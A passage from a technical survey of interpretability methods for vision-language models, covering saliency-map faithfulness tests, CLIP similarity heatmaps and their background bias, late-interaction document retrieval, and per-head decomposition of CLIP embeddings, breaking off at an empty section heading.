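The comparison shows that some maps track influence better than others on this model, but without a random order of pixels as a baseline, it doesn't show how far the weakest are above chance. *AnswerMap* (2026) includes a random baseline for a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The researchers divided each image into 64 cells, covered the eight that a map ranked highest, and counted how many correct answers changed. TextVQA contains questions about text in photographs, and GQA contains questions about objects and their relations.

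| Map | TextVQA, gray fill | TextVQA, blur | GQA, gray fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap* | 53.4% | 54.0% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 49.0% | 18.2% |
| Attention relevance | 36.8% | 36.5% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 19.3% | 3.0% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 8.7% | 4.5% |

Occlusion and attention relevance clearly beat random cells on both sets of questions. Raw attention beats them only on TextVQA, and attention rollout doesn't beat them by a meaningful margin on either set. In the *Saliency-R1* experiment, however, rollout did much better than raw attention at 30% deletion. The two studies differ in model, task and amount hidden, and a ranking of methods evidently doesn't carry over from one setting to another.

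Occlusion measures whether a region is necessary, so when two regions show the same thing, like the two cows in the meadow, it gives both a low score. The *AnswerMap* method avoids this by measuring whether a region is sufficient. It cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns and has the model answer, for each strip by itself, whether the thing in question is there. A strip that contains one of the cows is enough for a "yes". A cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability for its column.

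In some models, attention can also predict the effect of hiding image regions. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) tested this on a model with a "visual grounder", a component that picks out image regions. Covering the regions the grounder attended to most lowered accuracy on V\*, a visual question-answering benchmark, from 83.8% to 36.5%. Covering the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%.

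A concentrated attention map does not indicate a correct answer, though. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.001 between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was correct in three families of models. Yet masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points, so those patches did affect the answers.

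*Saliency-R1* also used its maps as a training signal. It rewarded the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL for placing more of its map inside boxes that people had drawn around the relevant region. The share of the map inside the boxes rose from 19% to 30%, and 12 volunteers rated the new maps 4.5 out of 5, up from 3.6. A separate experiment showed that the trained model relies more on those regions. Noise inside the boxes lowered its accuracy by 5 to 6 points more than the original model's, while noise outside the boxes lowered both by about the same amount. The overlap and the ratings are not evidence of this greater reliance, because the training rewarded overlap directly.

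### What the filler does to the result

Hiding part of an image usually means replacing it with a filler, and the choice of filler can affect the results. *AnswerMap*'s results were nearly the same with gray and blur. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested maps for a breast MRI classifier with three fixed fillers and with attention masking, which needs no filler because it stops the network from reading the hidden patches. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

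| Map | Black | White | Darkest value in the image | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black filler, every map scores about as badly as a random order, but with attention masking the same maps score far better than random. The "black" in this experiment was a value well below anything in the scans, so even a few black patches in unimportant places disrupted the classifier. Confidence then fell quickly whichever patches the researchers removed, so good and bad maps got similar scores. The top-scoring method also changed with the filler, from gradient attention rollout with black to Grad-CAM with white, by a small margin each time.

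*Saliency-R1* shows signs of a similar problem. On another dataset, OpenPSG, restoring the 5% of pixels that ATTN-LRP ranked highest onto a blank canvas gave a score of −11.8, meaning the original answer was less likely with those pixels visible than with no image at all. Showing the model a few scattered fragments on an empty background apparently lowers the answer's likelihood, so the score at this point is weak evidence of the map's quality.

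Using an image generator to paint a plausible background over a hidden region isn't neutral either. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) found that flaws in the painted area change the captions a model writes and draw its attention toward that area. A convincing replacement also adds new evidence, so if the generator replaces a cow with a rock, the new score reflects both the missing cow and the added rock.

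The size of the hidden pieces also matters, though *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* didn't vary it. Hiding a small piece often has no effect because the model can infer what's missing from the surroundings. Hiding a large piece removes more of the evidence, but the piece may cover two objects at once, and a small tumor may fill only a fraction of it. The test doesn't measure detail finer than the pieces. Running it at two or three sizes shows whether the ranking of the maps depends on piece size.

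Tests on models that write their answers need a further precaution. If a researcher hides an umbrella in the image and lets the model write a new caption, the word "umbrella" may not appear, leaving nothing to compare. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) therefore keeps the original caption fixed and measures how the probability of that word changes. But the earlier words also stay fixed, so an earlier mention of rain can keep "umbrella" likely even when the umbrella is hidden.

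### What a failed test can mean

If hiding the region that a saliency map marks doesn't change the model's output, the map may be wrong, the model may not have used the image, or the test may not have been able to detect a good map.

The easiest thing to check is whether the model uses the image, by asking the same questions with a blank picture or no picture. LLaVA-RAD's answers matched its own text-only answers 99.1% of the time, so they depended very little on the X-ray. An accurate saliency map for such a model would be nearly empty, but if the program rescales the map's colors, the user still sees a hot spot.

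Checking the test requires a case in which the right answer is known. Questions about printed text are convenient because the answer is usually in one place, so covering the words should change the model's response. If it doesn't, the filler or the size of the pieces is probably at fault. Covering random regions of the same size is an equally important control. In the breast MRI test, black filler would have led researchers to reject every map if they had not also tested a random order, which showed that the filler was at fault.

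Failing a test counts against a saliency map if the model uses the image and the test works on known cases. The evidence is strongest when another map passes the same test on the same model and questions. On GQA, for example, occlusion passed while raw attention did no better than random cells. Even then, a region can look unimportant because the same evidence appears elsewhere in the image, so it is worth hiding the marked regions together before rejecting the map.

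## Similarity heatmaps and late-interaction retrieval

A similarity heatmap colors each patch of an image by how closely its token matches a text. It can look just like a saliency map, but it requires only one run of the image encoder and one of the text encoder, without computing gradients or hiding parts of the input. Most CLIP models don't use these patch similarities to compute the score, while late-interaction models, a newer design for searching documents, compute it by summing some of them.

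### From patch tokens to colors

*Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) uses the standard recipe to label every pixel of a photograph:

1. Run the image through the encoder and keep the patch tokens of the last layer, which CLIP normally discards.
2. Apply the final normalization and the matrix that takes the class token into the shared image-text space.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each resulting vector and the embedding of a text such as "a photo of a cow."
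4. Arrange the similarities in the grid of patches and enlarge the grid to the size of the image, blending neighboring values.

A CLIP ViT-B/32 produces only 7 × 7 = 49 similarities for a 224-pixel image. Any smooth outline in its heatmap comes from the blending in step 4.

To draw the map, programs usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, as Ghazanfari and colleagues did with their gradient maps. This step is called min-max normalization:

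rescaled value = (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

The table applies it to invented similarities with the word "cow" in two photographs, only one of which contains a cow.

| Patch | Cow photo, similarity | Cow photo, rescaled | Other photo, similarity | Other photo, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.102 | 0.2 |
| Highest | 0.30 | 1 | 0.110 | 1 |

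The two heatmaps have the same colors, although no patch in the second photograph matches "cow" much better than any other. Printing the lowest and highest similarity beside each map, or using one fixed color scale for a set of images, would make this difference visible.

Turning a heatmap into an outline also requires a threshold. On the Pascal VOC photographs, *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* tries a range of thresholds for the background and reports the best result. That result measures how well the map can separate objects from background at the best threshold, which a user with a new photograph wouldn't know.

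### Why the map isn't the score

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, write out the calculations behind the score and the map. With P as the matrix that leads into the shared space, they are

score = cos(P · class token, text vector)

map value of patch i = cos(P · patch token i, text vector)

CLIP computes its image-text score by comparing only the final class token with the text embedding. In the last layer, the class token attends to the patch tokens from the previous layer. The final patch tokens are produced at the same time as the final class token, and CLIP doesn't use them afterward. Setting them all to zero would erase the heatmap but leave the score exactly the same.

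CLIP's training loss doesn't apply to these final patch tokens either. They pass through the same matrices as the class token, so some resemblance to the text can carry over, but not necessarily in the right place. *PEARL* (2026) observes that training focused on the class token often leaves the exchange of information among patches noisy and spatially inconsistent.

### Maps that favor the background

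When Li and colleagues drew these maps in 2022, they found that the background was usually closer to the name of an object than the object was. This happened in vision transformers and in convolutional networks. A year later, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, measured the effect on five CLIP encoders and four collections of labeled images. Their measure is

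score contrast = average map value on the object − average map value elsewhere

The measure runs from −100 to 100, and a useful map should score well above zero. All 20 combinations of encoder and collection scored below zero, between −9.9 and −27.9. Because the measure uses rescaled maps, it shows the direction of the bias but not its size in cosine similarity.

As a remedy, the 2022 paper proposed subtracting the map from 1 so that dark patches become bright. In Li and colleagues' later comparison, this raised the overlap with labeled objects from 17.4% to 37.4% on Pascal VOC with CLIP ViT-B/16. Attention relevance reached only 30.6%. Inverting a map adds no information about how CLIP works, so a higher overlap score alone doesn't make a map a better explanation.

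The two papers explain the bias differently. In 2022, Li and colleagues attributed it to the way CLIP combines the patches into one vector. They first swapped in an image encoder with much cleaner attention, and the maps still favored the background. They then froze CLIP and trained new projection layers with different ways of combining the patches. Averaging preserved the bias, whereas taking the maximum of each coordinate removed it. In 2023, Li and colleagues attributed the bias to attention in the last layers, where patches on an object often attend to unrelated parts of the picture. The explanations are compatible. A class token that takes a weighted average over the patches can produce much the same result whether the information about the cow is in the patches over the cow or those over the grass, so training does little to keep it in place.

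The maps also had bright spots in odd places, which stayed much the same across texts. To find out why, the 2023 study gave CLIP an empty text. The resulting map closely resembled the maps for real category names, so a large part of a raw heatmap does not depend on the word the user typed. This fits Bilgiç and colleagues' finding that the embeddings of unrelated category names have much in common.

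### CLIP Surgery

Li and colleagues proposed two repairs under the name CLIP Surgery. Both use CLIP's existing weights without further training.

The first changes the attention. Ordinarily, the products of queries and keys decide how much each token reads from the others, and the values are what it reads. With Q, K and V as tables of these vectors, and leaving out a scale factor, the change is

original attention: softmax(QKᵀ) V

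modified attention: softmax(VVᵀ) V

In the modified version, each token attends to tokens whose value vectors are similar to its own. A patch on a cow then attends mostly to itself and to other patches on the cow, even if the original queries and keys would have made it attend to the grass.

Making this change in several layers disrupts the model, because each layer receives inputs unlike those in training. Li and colleagues therefore let the original network run as usual and collect the modified attention outputs on a second path that starts partway through the network. The second path also leaves out the MLPs, since their outputs tended to point away from the correct text. The table shows how each step changed the score contrast for CLIP ViT-B/16 on the PASCAL Context images.

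| Version | Score contrast |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | −16.7 |
| Modified attention in the last layer only | 29.1 |
| Modified attention in several layers | −7.7 |
| Several layers, on a second path | 32.3 |
| Several layers, on a second path without MLPs | 34.3 |

Changing one layer produces most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the mixing in that layer causes much of the background bias.

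The second repair removes what the categories have in common. Li and colleagues describe it as an operation on products of image and text features, but it simplifies to

corrected similarity = patch · text("cow") − patch · (weighted average of all the category texts)

The weights favor categories that match the whole image well. Suppose a patch on the cow has a similarity of 0.22 with "cow" and 0.18 with the weighted average, while a patch of fence has 0.26 with both. The raw map is brighter on the fence, but subtracting the weighted average leaves 0.04 for the cow patch and 0 for the fence patch. For a single sentence with no list of categories, the method subtracts the similarity to an empty text instead.

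The correction subtracts the same amount from every category's score at a given patch, so the best-fitting category there stays the same. It does change how patches compare with one another, in a way that depends on which other categories the user listed.

Together, the repairs raised the overlap with labeled objects on Pascal VOC from 17.4% to 55.8%. CLIP Surgery also came first in Schneider's tests on paintings. It can replace a person's mouse clicks in Segment Anything, a program that outlines an object from points marked on it.

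### Whether a modified run explains the original model

CLIP's accuracy at recognizing several objects in one image was 47.09 both before and after the attention repair, because Li and colleagues kept the original path for recognition. The map therefore comes from a calculation that the original score doesn't use. Applying the second repair to the class token raised accuracy to 52.61, but it did so by changing the score, and a map of the new score need not explain the original one.

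Some modified maps stay closer to the original calculation. MaskCLIP, now a common reference method, drops the query-key mixing in the last layer and keeps only each patch's own value. In the original model, the class token receives a weighted sum of these same values, so a MaskCLIP map roughly shows what each patch could contribute. But the map leaves out the attention weights, which determine how much each patch does contribute. Suppose one patch has a similarity of 0.4 and an attention weight of 0.001, while another has a similarity of 0.1 and a weight of 0.2. The first looks four times as bright, but the second contributes 50 times as much. The exact breakdown in the next section is based on multiplying these two quantities.

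A repaired map can therefore support the claim that CLIP's weights hold information that matches a certain word near a certain place in the image. The background bias doesn't refute this claim, because the modified attention recovers the information without training. The map doesn't show whether the score depends on that place, and testing this requires hiding the place and checking whether the unmodified model's score changes.

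### Later encoders

The bias also appears in later models. In *CLIP Tricks You*, Lee and Choi (2026) used photographs in which people had outlined and described an object. They ranked all 576 patches of each photograph by similarity to the description. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the patches that lay mostly on the object were concentrated near the bottom of the ranking. The same was true of MetaCLIP, which was trained on more and better data, and of SigLIP, which was trained with a different loss.

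Lee and Choi put this to practical use. Generative models run faster if they process fewer patches, and an earlier method kept those most similar to the text. In models that outline objects, that method discarded much of the object. Lee and Choi kept the least similar patches instead, which worked far better. With a third of the patches, the model retained about 90% of its performance. The low-similarity patches don't account for all of this, because the method also keeps some patches that contribute strongly to the class token.

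They attribute the reversal to training that aligns only the class token and the end-of-text token, which leaves patches on the object with a weak training signal. The text encoder may also contribute to the reversal. In CLIP's last text layer, the end-of-text token gives 68% of its attention to the start-of-text token and only 14% to the words describing the object. But attention weights don't establish what the text vector contains.

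In *TIPSv2*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer encoders by labelling each image patch with the category whose text embedding is most similar to the patch's own. The table shows the overlap between predicted and correct labels, averaged over categories. VOC21 has 20 object categories plus background, and ADE150 has 150 categories.

| Encoder | VOC21 | ADE150 |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, SO/14 | 26.8 | 15.6 |
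| TIPS, largest (ViT-g) | 19.7 | 2.6 |
| TIPS, smaller (ViT-L) | 30.5 | 20.8 |
| TIPSv2, ViT-L | 44.4 | 24.7 |

The largest TIPS model is almost useless at this task on ADE150, even though it finds the right caption for a photograph about as often as the largest SigLIP 2 (74.0% against 72.8% on MS COCO, and 93.0% against 95.4% on Flickr30K, another photo collection). Evidently, an encoder can match whole images to captions very well even when its patches match words badly. Cao and colleagues took values from the last layer for their own models, as MaskCLIP does, so doing that doesn't prevent the problem.

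The smaller TIPS model's advantage is surprising because it learned from the larger one. Cao and colleagues traced the advantage to the training loss. The large model was trained partly to fill in hidden patches, and its loss covered only those patches, so the tokens of visible patches could drift. The smaller model was trained to reproduce its teacher's tokens for every patch. When the researchers extended the large model's loss to visible patches and trained it again, its ADE150 score rose from 3.5 to 17.6. Adding the same loss to CLIP also helped. The quality of a heatmap thus depends heavily on whether training constrained individual patches, which a user can't infer from the model's size or its search results.

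### Late interaction

Late-interaction models use patch similarities in the score itself. The best known is ColPali, which searches for document pages by their appearance. It keeps 1,024 vectors for a page, one for each cell of a 32 × 32 grid, and one vector for each token of the query. The model encodes the page and the query separately, so they interact only when it compares the vectors. Qiao, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Insights into Visual Document Retrieval with Late Interaction*, give the formula, known as MaxSim:

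score = Σ_i max_j cos(q_i, d_j)

For each query token q_i, the model finds the most similar patch d_j, then adds up these highest similarities. In the invented example below, the query has two tokens and the page has three patches.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query token 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Query token 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The score is 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5. A heatmap for token 1 would be brightest on patch 1, and its value of 0.7 is one of the terms in the sum. But if patch 1 is deleted and the other vectors stay the same, patch 3 becomes token 1's best match, with a similarity of 0.6. The score then drops to 1.4, a decrease of 0.1 rather than 0.7.

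Deleting patch 3 alone lowers the score by 0.5, because token 2 has no good alternative, and deleting patch 2 doesn't change the score. Deleting patches 1 and 3 together lowers it by 1.0, more than the 0.6 total from deleting them separately, because token 1 then loses both its best and second-best matches. A patch's effect on the score depends on how much better it matches a token than the next-best patch does, which the brightness of a single patch doesn't show.

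Keeping separate vectors improves search. Qiao and colleagues used the same data and settings to retrain ColPali and a version that averages everything into one vector per page. On a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 100, ColPali scored 83.0 and the single-vector version scored 55.9.

### Deleting a vector and covering its pixels

A bright patch may not be where the evidence is, even though these similarities enter the score. ColPali passes the patches through a vision encoder and then through a larger vision-language model, and attention in both can mix information from the rest of the page into each patch's vector.

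Deleting a vector from the sum is therefore a different test from covering the same part of the page and running the model again. In the example, patch 3 might match token 1 partly because its vector includes information from patch 1. Covering patch 1 could then lower that similarity from 0.6 to 0.4, and the score would fall to 1.2 even if nothing else changed. Deleting the vector shows what the final sum depends on, while covering the pixels tests the whole model but has the usual problems of choosing a filler.

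Training doesn't tie a match to the right location either. *NeoMME* (Lac and Wu, 2026) describes a family of document encoders trained with a similar score, in which the learning signal for each query token goes only to the highest-scoring patch vector. The loss rewards high similarity anywhere on the correct page, so if a blank patch next to a word scores highest, training makes it an even better match.

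### Which patches the query words match

Qiao and colleagues looked at which patches best matched the words in the query "What services does Health Team Works provide?" on a page that answers it. The word "works" matched a patch containing "works", and "services" and "does" matched a patch containing "service". But "health" and "team" matched the patches just above the printed words. The best matches for "provide" were a patch with the letters "ctices" and a patch of white background.

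They conclude that query words tend to match patches that contain the same or similar words, or patches next to those. For page images, this conclusion rests on case studies, since they had no automatic way to decide whether a patch contains a given word. The case studies show that a bright patch can be off by one row or have no visible connection to the query, but not how often that happens.

ColPali also adds special tokens to the end of every query, and they take part in MaxSim like any others. Qiao and colleagues measured how well ColPali ranks pages using only one kind of token.

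| Test set | All tokens | Query words only | Special and prompt tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 94.0 | 94.3 | 85.5 |
| arXivQA | 82.2 | 81.9 | 59.7 |
| Shift | 76.0 | 75.4 | 50.6 |
| TabFQuAD | 84.1 | 84.4 | 72.6 |

Dropping the extra tokens hardly changes the ranking, which is reassuring if a heatmap covers only the query's words. However, the extra tokens rank pages surprisingly well by themselves, even though they often match white background. They have no meaning of their own, so they must have picked up the query's content from its words, and the blank patches must have picked up some of the page's content. A heatmap of the words leaves out the extra tokens' contribution, which may still make up a good deal of a particular page's score.

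### From patches to regions

A search engine that returns a whole page leaves the reader to find the answer on it. Georgiou (2025), in *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation*, uses the patch similarities to narrow the search. Text-recognition software first divides the page into regions such as paragraphs, tables and captions. Each patch then gets its highest similarity to any query token, and each region gets an average of the patches it overlaps:

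region score = Σ_j overlap(region, patch j) × score(patch j) / Σ_j overlap(region, patch j)

The overlap here is the IoU of the region and the patch. Dividing by the total overlap keeps large regions from scoring higher merely because they contain more patches. Georgiou also tried other ways of combining the patch scores, including taking the highest.

These patch scores differ from each patch's effect on the page's score. In the example with two query tokens, the three patches would get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, while deleting them one at a time lowers the page's score by 0.1, 0 and 0.5. This difference may help readers find an answer, since a second copy of the answer is still worth showing. But the map no longer explains why the page ranked where it did.

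Georgiou tested the method on 1,619 questions about scientific papers, each with a reference box marking the evidence on the page. With ColQwen3-4B, a newer model of the ColPali type, the method reached an IoU of at least 0.5 with the box for 59.7% of the questions. Based on 15 regions per page, Georgiou estimates that a region chosen at random would do so for about 6.7%. That figure understates how well an uninformed method could do, because Georgiou's method kept about 71% of the text on the pages.

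A smaller test, on 80 questions, gives another reason for caution. Settings lenient enough to keep every region had a hit rate of 68.8%, however they combined the patch scores, and most stricter settings scored exactly the same. If keeping every region does as well as filtering, the hit rate is weak evidence that the heatmap highlighted the right place.

In 414 of the 487 failures that Georgiou classified, the text-recognition software had not produced any region that fit the evidence, so no heatmap could have selected one. Results also varied by field, from 78.1% for electrical engineering to 28.7% for mathematics. Small targets may be part of the reason. A label of 50 × 20 pixels fills only about 46% of the area of the 14-pixel patches it touches, so its score includes a lot of its surroundings. Georgiou also warns that relevance can spread between related but distant parts of a page, such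 as a header and its paragraph.

### Matches with no place on the page

Lac and Wu show a NeoMME heatmap for the word "hour" in a question about electricity generation. It highlights the areas around a chart's title, its horizontal axis label and the numbered hours. They take this as a sign that the model has learned to read printed text, but they call the map a qualitative diagnostic and give two reasons why it can't fully explain the score.

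Some of the stored vectors have no location on the page. NeoMME divides a page of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels into 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches, but it stores 4,162 vectors. The other 66 mark the start of the input, the start of the image and the end of each row of patches. The best match for a query word can be one of these markers, in which case the similarity that enters the score doesn't appear on the heatmap. A program can at least detect this by checking whether the best-matching vector belongs to a patch.

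Similarity heatmaps can also show bright spots on empty background. Earlier research found that vision transformers produce some background tokens with unusually large values, which seem to hold information about the whole image. Lac and Wu suspect that some of NeoMME's background responses come from such tokens, though they did not measure this.

Painting a blank white patch of a page white doesn't change the image, so the score must stay the same. If deleting that patch's vector still lowers the score, the vector was contributing to a match that the blank paper alone can't explain. Covering other parts of the page one at a time, and checking when the blank patch's similarity falls, would then help locate the source of the match.

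## Attention heads and what each contributes

Similarity heatmaps leave out attention weights. Including these weights makes it possible to break down CLIP's image embedding exactly, because each layer only adds to the class token. Gandelsman and colleagues extend this breakdown from whole layers to single attention heads and patches.

### From layers to heads and patches

In each layer, a head gives the class token a weighted mix of what it reads from all the tokens. The part that head h in layer l takes from token i, carried into the shared image-text space, is

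c(i, l, h) = P · α(i, l, h) · W(l, h) · z(i, l)

Here z is the token as it enters the layer, α is the attention weight the class token gives it, W is the head's matrix for turning what it reads into what it writes, and P maps the result into the shared space. Substituting this into the sum over layers gives

image embedding = initial class token term + MLP terms + Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i c(i, l, h)

CLIP ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads and 257 tokens (256 patches and the class token), so the triple sum has 98,688 terms. Each term is a vector in the same space as the text embeddings, and its dot product with a text embedding measures how far it moves the image toward that text. Adding up the terms over different indices answers different questions:

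contribution of head h in layer l = Σ_i c(i, l, h)

contribution of patch i = Σ_l Σ_h c(i, l, h)

The invented numbers below are dot products with the text "a photo of a cow", for a model with two heads and three patches.

| | Cow patch | Grass patch | Sky patch | Head total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Head B | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Patch total | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

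The cow and the grass contribute equally to the score, but through different heads. Someone who wanted the model to ignore the grass could remove head B's contribution and lose little of what comes from the cow.

The final normalization step complicates the sum slightly because it subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation that both depend on all the terms together. Gandelsman and colleagues record these two values during the normal run and treat them as constants. This makes the sum exact for that run, but a network without one of the terms would have a slightly different mean and standard deviation.

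The patch totals also form a heatmap. On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, it labeled 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 69.2% for an attention relevance method by Chefer and colleagues. Before scoring the map, Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted the average map for all class names, so it shows which areas favor one class over the average class. As in other heatmaps built from late tokens, a bright patch may reflect information from another part of the image.

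### Where the direct effects are

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by replacing them with their averages over the ImageNet validation images and measuring classification accuracy again. Replacing the direct effects of all the MLPs at once changed accuracy only slightly.

| Model | Original accuracy | MLP direct effects averaged | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 3.18 |
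| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 1.13 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 1.65 |

Averaging the attention layers had little effect on accuracy until it reached the last four, where accuracy fell drastically. The 64 heads in those layers of ViT-L therefore account for most of the differences between images that the classification uses.

The MLPs may still be important. Averaging removes only the part of a component's output that varies between images, so an MLP could add the same large vector for every image and still appear negligible. The test also left the MLPs' influence on later layers in place.

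### Labeling heads with TextSpan

A head's contribution is a vector in the image-text space, so sentences can describe the directions in which it varies. Gandelsman and colleagues devised the TextSpan algorithm to produce these descriptions.

1. Record one head's contribution to each of many images, and embed a large pool of candidate sentences.
2. Take the dot product of every sentence with every contribution, and choose the sentence whose dot products vary most between images.
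3. Remove the direction of the chosen sentence from all the contributions and all the other sentences.
4. Repeat until the list has the desired length.

Step 3 keeps the list from filling up with near-synonyms. Suppose a head's contributions to four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "sunset" at (0.8, 0.6) and "stripes" at (0, 1). The variances of the dot products are 9 for "red", 6.12 for "sunset" and 1 for "stripes", so TextSpan picks "red". After TextSpan removes that direction, "sunset" becomes (0, 0.6) and its variance falls to 0.36, while the variance for "stripes" is still 1. TextSpan therefore picks "stripes" next, even though "sunset" had the higher variance in the first round.

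The main pool contained 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. These are some of the results for ViT-L, slightly shortened.

| Layer and head | Top five descriptions | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| 22, head 1 | semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval, rectangular object, sphere | shapes |
| 22, head 11 | charcoal gray, sepia, white backdrop, high-contrast black and white, red | colors |
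| 23, head 10 | six subjects, four people, the number 3, the number 10, the number fifteen | counting |
| 21, head 4 | dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies, ancient castle walls | unclear |

Gandelsman and colleagues call head 10 of layer 23 a counting head, but three of its five descriptions mention numbers rather than groups of things. The head may respond to printed numerals as well as to the number of objects, and the label doesn't distinguish between the two. For heads like the one in the last row, they consider three explanations: the head has no coherent role, the pool of descriptions lacks the right one, or the head has a role only in combination with others.

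The pool of sentences affects the labels, even when they look sensible. After seeing the first results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more sentences about patterns they had noticed, such as colors and letters. Having many sentences about letters in the pool makes a "letters" label easier to find, and a property that no sentence mentions can't become a label.

As a check, the researchers kept only the part of each late head's contribution that its 60 chosen descriptions could express, and replaced everything else with its average. Accuracy was 72.77%, close to the original 75.25%. But ViT-L divides 1,024 numbers among 16 heads, so each head can vary in only 64 independent directions, and 60 descriptions were bound to keep most of the information. Better evidence for the labels is that the images to which a head contributed most along a description's direction generally fit that description.

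### The Waterbirds repair

If the labels are right, removing the heads for one property should change how the model uses that property. This can be checked on Waterbirds, a test set of bird photographs pasted onto other backgrounds. CLIP has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and it often misclassifies landbirds shown over water. The usual measure is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Gandelsman and colleagues used the TextSpan labels to pick out the heads for geographic or scene location, then removed their effect by averaging their direct contributions.

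| Model | Original | Best of five random removals | Location heads removed | Gain over original, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 11.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 25.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 6.1 |

Removing the selected heads from ViT-L raised accuracy on landbirds over water from 47.7% to 72.9% and on waterbirds over land from 66.2% to 77.8%. Accuracy hardly changed on the two easy groups, where the bird and background match. A weaker influence of the background explains this pattern better than a general improvement in bird recognition. However, the best random removal of ten heads also gained 10 points in ViT-L, so some of the 25-point gain may not depend on choosing the right heads. The gain was also much smaller in the other two models. In ViT-H, accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%, probably because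 the background had been helping.

The repair depends on a person who knows the false cue in advance and reads the labels. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) looks for the responsible heads by comparing the model's right and wrong predictions on images where the background points to the wrong class. The reasoning is that heads carrying the false cue should dominate when the model is wrong, and heads carrying the true cue when it is right. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 heads of a ViT-B CLIP in turn, without identifying their roles, and found that removing a single harmful head could raise average recall in image-text search by up to 1.2%.

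### How specialized the heads are

Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) applied TextSpan to six CLIP models in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*. They labeled five heads by hand and had ChatGPT label the other heads in the last four layers, using those five as examples. Their entanglement score measures how often heads share a label. Their association score is the share of heads with at least three TextSpan descriptions that fit the label.

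| Model | Training data | Entanglement (lower is better) | Association (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 0.520 | 0.145 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 0.166 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 0.562 |

The two large models do best on both measures, but only 36 of the 64 late heads in the best model (an association score of 0.562) have three descriptions that match their label. In the DataComp model, 7 of 48 do. For the smaller models, most head labels are guesses.

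Entanglement means that several heads share one property, which is a different problem from one head having several roles. It matters for repairs because someone who wants to remove color information has to find every color head. The entanglement score also depends on how broad the labels are. If ChatGPT had labeled both city streets and countries "places", more heads would have shared a label without any change in the model.

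Madasu and colleagues also built CLIP-InterpreT, a program for inspecting heads. A user can upload a picture and retrieve the images most similar to it according to one head or all heads with the same label. For a photograph of pandas, a color head in ViT-B/16 returned images with similar colors, while an animal head returned other animals. The program can also retrieve images for a text, draw one head's heatmap for a text, and contrast the heatmaps of two texts. These views show what a head responds to, which makes wrong labels easy to spot, but they don't show what the model would do without that head.

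### What direct effects leave out

The MLPs show how much a direct effect can miss. Each MLP consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed direction to a token in proportion to how active it is. Later attention heads can then carry that addition from the patches to the class token. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measure this route:

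second-order effect = Σ over later heads and tokens of (neuron's activity × attention weight) · P · W · (neuron's direction)

In ViT-B/32, the effects were largest for neurons in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. The late heads evidently pass on much of what these MLPs compute, and in the simple decomposition all of it counts as the heads' contribution. A "color head" may therefore be where color information enters the embedding, after earlier layers have recognized the color.

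Single neurons were highly selective, each with a sizable second-order effect on less than 2% of images, but many of them combined unrelated subjects such as ships and cars. Their labels also changed with the pool of texts they were drawn from. For one neuron, a pool of image descriptions gave a wooden sled, a wooden cutting board and beach accessories, while a pool of common words gave "woodworking", "cedar" and "heirloom". The common words suggest wood, which explains the sled and the cutting board but not the beach accessories.

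### Selecting heads in generative models

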